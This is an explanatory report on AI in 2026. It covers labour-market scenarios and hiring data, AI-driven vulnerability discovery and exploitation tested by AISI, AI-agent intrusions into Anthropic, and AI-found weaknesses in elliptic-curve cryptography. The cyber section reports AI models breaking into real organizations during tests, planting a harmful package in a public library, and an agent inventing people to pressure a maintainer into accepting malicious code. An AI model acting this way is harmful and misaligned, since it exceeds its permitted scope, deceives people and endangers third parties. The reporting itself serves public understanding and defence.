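Even when automation makes each worker more valuable, an industry may need fewer of them. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten, and customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. But if the price falls and customers buy far more calculators, the firm hires more workers.

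Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If workers become g times as productive, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is e, then the number of workers needed is multiplied by gᵉ⁻¹. A fourfold gain like the one in the O-ring example would halve employment at an elasticity of 0.5, leave it unchanged at 1, and double it at 1.5. So the same AI could shrink one profession and expand another, even if it did the same share of the work in both.

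Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson ask whether automation removes the expert or the inexpert parts of a job. In Gans's example, software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping. The remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, and employment may rise while wages fall.

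Employers can also change which tasks make up a job. If AI reads the scans, a hospital might have its radiologists spend more time with other doctors and monitor the AI, or it might hire a specialist to monitor it. This makes a job less secure even if part of it still needs a human. If ten accountants each have only an hour of client meetings left a day, their firm could keep one or two of them to hold all the meetings.

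### Which occupations and countries are exposed

Researchers usually estimate the reach of AI by judging which of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up considerably. The best-known estimate, from 2023, was that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks of 19%. Such figures measure only where the technology could be useful, though people often read them as forecasts of job losses. Gans and Goldfarb argue that averaging over tasks overstates displacement when the tasks depend on each other.

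An average can also hide jobs that are at risk. Imas compares management consultants, who do research, analysis, presentations and client work, with long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive. The consultants are more exposed to AI on the usual measures, but an AI that could drive reliably would take over nearly all of the drivers' work. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living, and companies already run autonomous trucks on limited routes. By Imas's reasoning, a machine with one superhuman skill could harm employment more than a chatbot with many good skills, if that one skill makes up most of someone's job.

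Countries differ for similar reasons. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores 141 countries by the average exposure of their occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Luxembourg, with its large financial sector, scores 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scores 0.14. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique. The share of white-collar workers explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with the necessary data, largely because more of them work in offices and sales.

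AI could reduce incomes in countries with little exposure of their own through remittances, the money that migrants send home. Remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP, and Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador depend heavily on remittances from the United States. If AI reduced wages in Russian or American cities, families who receive this money would lose income even if no employer near them used AI. But many migrants do physical work, which might pay more if AI affected only cognitive jobs. Murugan and colleagues measure a country's exposure by its whole workforce, so their index may overstate the danger to remittances.

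### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates how partial automation would affect a whole economy. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. It assumes that AI can directly affect only cognitive occupations, including management, the professions, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. Other workers, such as electricians and cleaners, continue as before, although demand for them may rise.

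Each scenario sets how much work AI can affect, how often people use it for that work, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that involves AI by 2030, which is 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one. That 30% equals nearly half of all cognitive work.

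| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses that replace the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
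| Wages in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and overall unemployment is higher than in the 2007–09 recession. That would be a large upheaval, even though GDP grows by 15% a year. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% because, when AI takes over a task, everything the employer paid a worker to do it goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper. Workers as a group would earn about as much as they would have without AI, so nearly all of the extra income would go to owners of capital.

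None of this requires general superintelligence. The AI in the extreme scenario does no physical work and only needs to be cheap and adequate at office tasks. But it does have to be fairly broad, so a system that was brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else would not produce this scenario. The AI can affect about four-fifths of the work in the cognitive group (50 of 62 percentage points), even though that group includes nurses, teachers and salespeople, who do many things that a computer can't.

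Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios, and the more dramatic inputs are assumptions about 2030 rather than extrapolations of measured trends. For comparison, they surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how people would use it. The median answers implied GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. These expectations are probably a weak guide to what will happen.

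Who loses also depends strongly on how quickly wages are assumed to adjust, although cognitive workers are severely harmed in the extreme scenario either way. If their wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages fell very slowly, unemployment in the group would reach 24%.

The other assumption is about how easily companies can obtain more computers and other capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock grows to 56% above its path without AI, which helps wages because workers benefit from having more equipment. If capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, average wages would be 9% lower than without AI instead of 10% higher.

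Modest technology can therefore be bad for workers too. Korinek and colleagues also model a case that combines the substantial scenario's AI with scarce capital, frequent replacement, no new tasks for people and slow movement between occupations. GDP rises by 7.2%, but it would take 84% of that gain to keep cognitive workers' incomes where they would otherwise have been, compared with only about a third in the original extreme scenario. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* similarly argues that workers would be better off if AI far exceeded people at the jobs it replaced, because an employer who saves 5% by replacing someone creates very little new wealth to compensate them with. Even if there is enough wealth to compensate workers, they may lack the political power to get it.

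The model leaves out several things that could make the disruption worse. It has no recessions or financial panics, and unemployed workers don't reduce demand for what other workers produce. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. It also leaves out advances in robotics, which might stop wages in physical jobs from rising by a third. But it may also miss gains for people who keep the most valuable part of a job, because it treats workers within each group as identical and doesn't include the focus mechanism.

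### What has happened to hiring so far

The effects up to late 2026 do not resemble the extreme scenario. Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026) reports that forecasters expected American unemployment to hold at 4.1% in November. It also reports that more than a quarter of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least six months, the highest share since 2021. Korinek and colleagues expect the three scenarios to stay close together until after 2027, so the effects so far don't rule any of them out.

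The largest dataset comes from the payroll processor ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. However, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

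AI is a plausible cause, because the declines are largest in occupations where people use it mainly to replace human work. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and account for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. That seems right, and a larger sample wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers still wouldn't know what employers would have done without AI.

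Government surveys point to the same slowdown in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they weren't leaving or losing jobs any faster. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo 2026) found that job finding and job switching both fell more among workers in occupations with high exposure to AI and high use of it.

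AI can't fully explain the fall in the overall job-finding rate since mid-2023, because workers less exposed to it account for about half of that fall, according to Borovičková and Macaluso's *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026). An earlier Richmond Fed brief in their series found that the rate fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025 for people with a strong attachment to work, but by only 2 points for others, a larger difference than in any previous recession. AI is one possible cause of this unusual pattern. Graduates' advantage in finding work, however, began to shrink around 2000, according to Kaymak in Business Journal Daily's *Job advantage for college grads shrinks, economic adviser says*.

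Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used a national household survey and compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years, because graduate unemployment is always higher in summer. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader measure hadn't risen significantly either. They found some evidence that unemployment was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work remotely.

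These findings are compatible, mainly because a fall in employment in one group of occupations doesn't have to cause unemployment. Suppose 100 young workers are in exposed occupations and 100 are in others. If ten who would have become programmers or analysts work in shops or hospitals instead, the groups become 90 and 110. Employment in exposed occupations is then 18% lower relative to the others, but nobody is unemployed. Some graduates may also stay at university, in which case neither of Fairlie and Wu's measures would necessarily count them. Their household survey also covers far fewer recent graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a small increase.

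Slower job finding can also raise unemployment only slightly. In normal times, according to Korinek and colleagues, about 0.63% of cognitive workers enter unemployment each month and 2.9% are unemployed, which implies that roughly 21% of the unemployed find work each month. If that rate fell by a fifth and nothing else changed, unemployment in the group would settle at 3.6%. An increase of 0.7 points would be hard to see in the national figures, especially if it affected mostly the young. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, written for the Dallas Fed, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) similarly found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and only a slight effect on overall unemployment.

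It is probably the case that young people have a harder time entering occupations exposed to AI, that AI explains part of this, and that the total effect is still small. This harms the people affected, but it is far from a large upheaval. Imas predicts on theoretical grounds that AI's effects will appear in wages before employment, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in employment and little change in base pay. Wages that adjust slowly could explain this, as they do in Korinek and colleagues' model.

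### Job cuts that come before the AI can do the work

Employers can stop hiring for a job before AI is able to do it. Suppose a trainee costs a firm $20,000 a year more than the trainee produces for two years, then earns the firm a profit of $15,000 a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the firm gains $110,000. If managers expect AI to take over the work four years from now, they expect only two profitable years and a net loss of $10,000, so they don't hire. This can happen even if AI is useless at the job today and never learns to do it.

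Expectations of this kind would affect young people first, since experienced workers have already repaid the cost of their training, and would reduce hiring without causing many dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found this same pattern, so their data alone can't show how much of the gap comes from AI that already does the work and how much comes from expectations about AI.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues that firms have used AI as an excuse for job cuts. In a remark that Fairlie and Wu quote, he says AI wasn't good enough until December 2025 to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in technology companies and has reason to play down AI's effect on jobs, and "any" is surely too strong. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had documented the gap for young workers by August 2025, when AI was much weaker, so some of that early decline probably came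 from expectations about AI or from unrelated causes, such as earlier overhiring.

Industry leaders' predictions may influence employers' plans. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, worried publicly that graduates in 2026 would face their highest unemployment in years. The summer figures didn't support Fink's concern. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) describes another way publicity alone could matter. If people find work less meaningful once a machine can do it, a developer can gain by demonstrating the machine publicly before selling it. Employers may then have to pay more to keep people, which makes the machine a better bargain. The model is theoretical, but it separates an AI's quality from how much attention it gets.

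Investors can react even earlier than employers. Software companies' shares fell in early 2026 as investors worried that AI would let customers replace their products. Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, so the fall doesn't show that AI could already replace those products. For example, if a company earns $8 a year for each share, and investors want a return of 8% and expect the profits to continue forever, the share is worth $100. If they come to believe that the profits will stop after 15 years, it is worth $68, even if the company hasn't lost any customers. A one-in-three chance of this would lower the price by about a tenth. A company whose shares have fallen finds it harder to raise money and may stop hiring.

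Mistakes of this kind are partly reversible. A firm that stopped hiring too early can start again, although after several years it may find few people with the experience it needs. The greater risk is that many firms act on the same prediction at once. In Korinek and colleagues' description of normal times, 0.92% of all workers enter unemployment each month and about 23% of the unemployed find a job. If employers everywhere hired unemployed people at half the usual rate, and nothing else changed, unemployment would rise from 3.8% to nearly 6% within six months and eventually settle at about 7.3%. That is below the unemployment rate in a deep recession, but the calculation assumes that people who can't find work go on spending as before. If they spent less, other firms would lose sales and some would lay off more workers.

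## Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software may reach thousands of organizations in a day, whereas employers take months to change how many people they hire. Flaws that attackers can use to gain access or do damage are called vulnerabilities. AI is well suited to finding them because the search mostly involves reading code, and a computer can often check whether a suspected flaw is real.

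An attack that uses a software flaw usually has four stages. First, the attacker finds the flaw. Second, the attacker turns it into a working attack, called an exploit. This is a separate job because many flaws only make a program crash. Third, the attacker enters an organization's network and moves from one computer to another toward something valuable. Finally, the attacker does the damage, for example by copying secret files or locking a hospital's records until the hospital pays.

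AI has advanced unevenly across these stages. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's model Claude Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at the first two stages. In tests, AI agents can also take over a small, undefended network. There is much less evidence that they can stay hidden from an alert security team or cause lasting damage. Outside tests, people still seem to choose most of the targets.

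### What tests measured in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

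AISI also estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could reliably do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. For the best models, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then went well beyond the trend. It solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had none hard enough to find the model's limit.

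These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, used the same network to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it.

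| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Best US models as of July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. The model starts with access to it, the designers made sure there is a route to full control, and nobody is watching for intruders. Setting off an alarm has no consequences, though it might end an attack on a real company. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

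AISI has a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it, though the model got stuck on the ordinary office computers rather than the industrial controls. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The joint study also tested the second stage of an attack separately, by asking models to build exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code, for 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 achieved it for none. So in July a model could be fairly good at moving through an undefended network and still be unable to build exploits that the best models could build.

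### How Anthropic restricted access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it to the public. It gave access to a group of large companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the model's 244-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling. In the card, Anthropic reports that the model had outgrown capture-the-flag benchmarks and could find and exploit unknown flaws without help, according to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary.

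Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. The company says the model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers of both programs have since fixed the flaws.

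Restricting access to Mythos didn't fully work. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorized people gained access after a breach at one supplier was followed by another at Mercor, a company that handles data for AI developers. A practitioner writing in Security Magazine attributed the failure of the controlled release to a contractor and a lucky guess.

Competitors also caught up quickly. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Models that anyone can download matter even more, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them, and users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of these models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. With that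 lag, they would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that the pattern may not apply to a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, and Kimi K3 was still well short of it in July.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations. In October, the company opened three tiers of access to its strongest models for security professionals who pass its checks. Restricting access this way seems to give defenders a head start of some months. The value of that head start depends on how much they can repair in that time.

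### The race between exploit and repair

When a company releases a repair, known as a patch, it also gives attackers a clue, because they can compare the new code with the old. Attackers then try to build an exploit while users install the patch. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals use the same program, and that every h days half of those still exposed install the patch. If attackers need t days to build an exploit, the number of hospitals still exposed when it is ready is

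E = 1,000 × 2^(−t/h)

Together, the hospitals remain exposed for about 1.44 × h × E hospital-days. The table compares a time before AI, when building an exploit took three months, with a time when AI can build one in six hours.

| Time to build the exploit | Time for half of hospitals to patch | Hospitals exposed when it is ready | Hospital-days of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 125 | 5,400 |
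| 6 hours | 30 days | 994 | 43,000 |
| 6 hours | 10 days | 983 | 14,200 |

The faster exploit leaves nearly eight times as many hospitals exposed. If hospitals patch three times as fast, the number exposed at the start hardly changes, but total exposure falls by two-thirds. Faster patching would help a lot against a gang that can attack only a few hospitals a week, but it would do almost nothing against an automated attack on all of them at once. Stopping that attack would require a defense that works without the patch.

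A median of 30 days may be too low. The 2026 edition of a yearly security breach study by Verizon, the telecommunications company, covered more than 13,000 organizations. CyberScoop reports that their median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be used by attackers, down from 38%.

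Some accounts blame AI for this. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, says that AI is speeding up attacks, which now take hours instead of months. But Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. Organizations were already falling behind on repairs, and AI is making that problem worse.

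Attackers were also getting faster before Mythos. The security firm Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means attacks began before the patch was released. The average includes only flaws that attackers used, so it doesn't mean they are a week ahead on every flaw. But attacks on those flaws already came so early that AI could save little time. Its larger effect may be to increase the number of flaws attackers can use and the number of people who can use them.

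### Break-ins by AI agents

In November 2025, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organizations. AI did about 80–90% of the tasks, according to *Anthropic Breach*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI. The hackers were already capable and used AI to do more, so the attack doesn't show what a beginner could have done with the same tool.

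The next year, AI agents broke into Anthropic. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the security startup Cathedral disclosed the intrusion on October 26. Cathedral ran its agents under a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's systems. It said the agents got in within 12 hours, through ordinary software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and administration. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

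Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on *The Washington Post*'s reporting, adds that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Cathedral's claim that it broke in within 12 hours can still be true if it counted only the time it spent on the route that worked.

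Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to American companies that weaknesses in everyday business software can endanger even the most advanced organizations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the program's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, said that the problem was serious and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though all companies face the risk.

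The case is good evidence that AI agents run by skilled people can get through the first three stages against a real company. It is weaker evidence about the damage they could do, because Cathedral wasn't trying to cause any and Anthropic noticed at least part of the intrusion. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard the break-in was or how many other companies were vulnerable to it.

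Other intrusions were accidental. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. None of the three had noticed, according to The Deep View. The organizations had active businesses and presumably some defenses, so these cases provide some of the evidence that AISI's simulated networks could not.

### Whether defenders gain in the end

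Defenders have some lasting advantages. A company can search its own code before releasing it, while attackers usually have to wait for the product. Suppose AI can find 100 flaws in a new program and the maker repairs 95 before release. An attacker with the same AI then has 5 left to find. Better AI helps both sides find more flaws, but the maker can still search first. One patch can also protect every customer who installs it.

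There is some evidence that AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws. Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing* reports that, using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also used AI models to examine its own research platform for two weeks, and found and fixed a flaw that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

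The advantage is smaller when the people who find a flaw can't repair it themselves. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, which are free for anyone to use and modify and often depend on volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down, because a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to repair. By contrast, companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though these included less serious ones.

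Repairs were still slow in September. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic listed only 202 of 26,153 suspected flaws as fixed. Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of them to anyone, so these numbers overstate the failure to repair. Of the roughly 2,300 flaws that it had reported and not withdrawn, maintainers had fixed about 9%. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, and Garrity, who works for a security vendor, couldn't reconcile the two totals.

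Many of the flaws may also be less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results don't settle whether he is right, because they mostly measure how well a model attacks. His complaint that Anthropic withholds the details is fair, though publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers.

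False or trivial reports also take up the time of the people who fix flaws. *Security Stagflation*, from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, says that too many reports have forced the closure of some programs that reward people for finding flaws, including the one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Delay is also risky, because an attacker could find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that different people often find the same ones.

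Old systems are the main exception to the optimistic case. If the maker of a hospital scanner has gone out of business, nobody will repair the flaws in its software, and each better AI model lets attackers exploit more of them. The owner can disconnect the scanner from the network or replace it, but replacing equipment across a health service or a power grid can take many years. AI will probably help defenders of browsers, phones and cloud services, which largely update themselves, but machines that nobody maintains may stay vulnerable until someone removes them, however good defensive AI becomes.

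### From a break-in to a society-wide failure

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that damaging cyberattacks at scale don't require general intelligence. The evidence from 2026 supports this for break-ins. But a large upheaval, such as the collapse of payments or hospital care for weeks, would require much more than one successful break-in.

The attack would first have to reach many organizations at once, most likely through software they share. Mythos Preview found a coding error in wolfSSL, a security program on billions of devices, that could have let criminals run a convincing copy of a bank's website. In early 2026, an AI-powered bot broke into software projects at Microsoft and other companies and took over the project for Trivy, a popular security tool (Resilient Cyber, *Week of March 2, 2026*, 2026).

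Shared software can also spread an attack further than the attacker knows. In one of the July incidents, an Anthropic model placed a harmful package in a public code library, and 15 systems unknown to the model downloaded it automatically, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. AISI's *Incident Report* describes another test that month, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' safeguards and allowed internet access, but it admits that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented the harm.

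Damage can also spread through links between organizations. Verizon found that breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose by 60% in a year (Hive Security, 2026). A hospital with perfect defenses still can't work normally if its laboratory, pharmacy supplier or electricity company has failed. But organizations that use different software are less likely to fail together, and an attacker would need a separate exploit for each kind.

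Slow recovery would do the most to turn an outage into an upheaval. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most organizations recovered within days, partly because CrowdStrike was trying to help and nobody had destroyed their data. Attackers often also target what victims need to recover. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says that ransomware, which locks systems until the victim pays, now leaves organizations with a choice to "pay or rebuild".

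Rebuilding takes longer when victims outnumber repair teams. Suppose a country has 100 teams, each of which can restore one hospital's computers in a week. If attackers disable 10 hospitals, all are working again after a week, and the country has lost 10 hospital-weeks of normal service. If attackers disable 500, the last 100 are restored only after five weeks, and the total loss is 100 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 1,500 hospital-weeks. Disabling 50 times as many hospitals therefore causes 150 times the loss, and patients have fewer working hospitals to go to in the meantime.

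Few attackers would want this outcome. Criminals need victims who can pay, and a government that shut down another country's hospitals would risk war. But AI that makes exploits cheaper means more groups could try, including some with less to lose. Hospitals and utilities can limit the damage by keeping backups that an intruder can't reach and by training staff to work without computers. These measures help even when the attack uses a flaw that nobody had found before.

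## Superhuman mathematics and the encryption of the internet

A flaw in the mathematics behind encryption affects every program that relies on it, even those without coding errors, whereas most software flaws affect one program and can be repaired by its maker. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the clearest real case so far of AI's skill at one subject affecting a system that nearly everyone depends on.

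### How strangers agree on a secret

Banks and messaging apps scramble data with a secret number, called a key, that both sides know. Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank that have never communicated agree on this key even if someone is listening.

Suppose everyone knows the numbers 101 and 2. The browser secretly picks 8 and the bank secretly picks 10. Each raises 2 to its secret power, divides by 101 and sends the remainder. The browser sends 54, because 2⁸ = 256 = 2 × 101 + 54, and the bank sends 14, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 10 × 101 + 14. The browser then raises the bank's 14 to the power 8, and the bank raises the browser's 54 to the power 10. After dividing by 101, both get a remainder of 84, which they can use as a shared key even though neither of them sent it.

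An eavesdropper who sees the 54 has to work out which power of 2 produced it. This is easy with 101, since there are only 100 powers to try, but nobody has published a practical method for numbers hundreds of digits long. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses the same idea with points on a curve. The private key is a number k of up to 78 digits, and the public key is the point you get by adding a known starting point to itself k times. A computer can find that point in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling, but finding k from the point is far harder. An older system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product alone.

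Public-key cryptography also makes digital signatures possible. The owner of a private key combines it with a message to produce a signature, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Someone who worked out the private key of the bank or the manufacturer could impersonate it.

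Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. A proof would have to rule out every possible method, including those no one has thought of. Cryptographers trust the systems mainly because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence now that AI has solved other problems that had stumped experts for decades.

### What a better attack would change

The best publicly known general attack on an N-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^(N/2) steps, roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. For example, if the private key is a number below 1,000,000, an attacker can write it as 1,000a + b, where a and b are both below 1,000. The attacker lists the points for all 1,000 values of b, then repeatedly subtracts 1,000 copies of the starting point from the public key until the result matches a point on the list. This takes at most about 2,000 steps,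 compared with up to a million for trying every key. Real attacks use a variant that doesn't need an enormous list.

A 256-bit key therefore takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to break. As an illustration, if someone found a method that needed only 2^(N/3) steps for an N-bit key, the same key would take about 2⁸⁵ steps.

| Steps per second | Time for 2¹²⁸ steps | Time for 2⁸⁵ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 11 quadrillion years | 1,200 years |
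| 10¹⁸ | 11 trillion years | 15 months |
| 10²¹ | 11 billion years | 11 hours |

The second number is still very large. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, estimates that 2⁸⁵ steps would take enough energy to boil a lake and cost around $100 million, though different assumptions give anything from $10 million to $1 billion. At that price, an attacker could afford to attack only a few very valuable keys. Cryptographers would call the system broken anyway, because they use the word for anything that gives less protection than its designers promised.

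Going from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁸⁵ steps makes the attack about 9 trillion times cheaper. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the same reduction in cost would take 86 years. A further mathematical improvement, to 2^(N/4), would reduce the number of steps to 2⁶⁴ and the cost from Cook's $100 million to about $50. Longer keys would provide some protection. A 384-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ steps to break with the first hypothetical method and 2⁹⁶ with the second.

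This kind of work suits current AI because a computer can check the results. A method that needs 2^(N/3) steps would break a 60-bit practice key in about a million steps, compared with a billion for the old method, and anyone could confirm that the recovered key was correct. An AI could therefore test its ideas with little computing power and without attacking a real system.

### From old suspicions to an official warning

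Some people distrusted the standard elliptic curves long before the 2026 findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate several curves for a US standard adopted in 2000. It didn't explain where the seeds came from, and some suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness. A curve can also be weak without anyone having sabotaged it.

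On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption standards that use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and it described a "significant threat".

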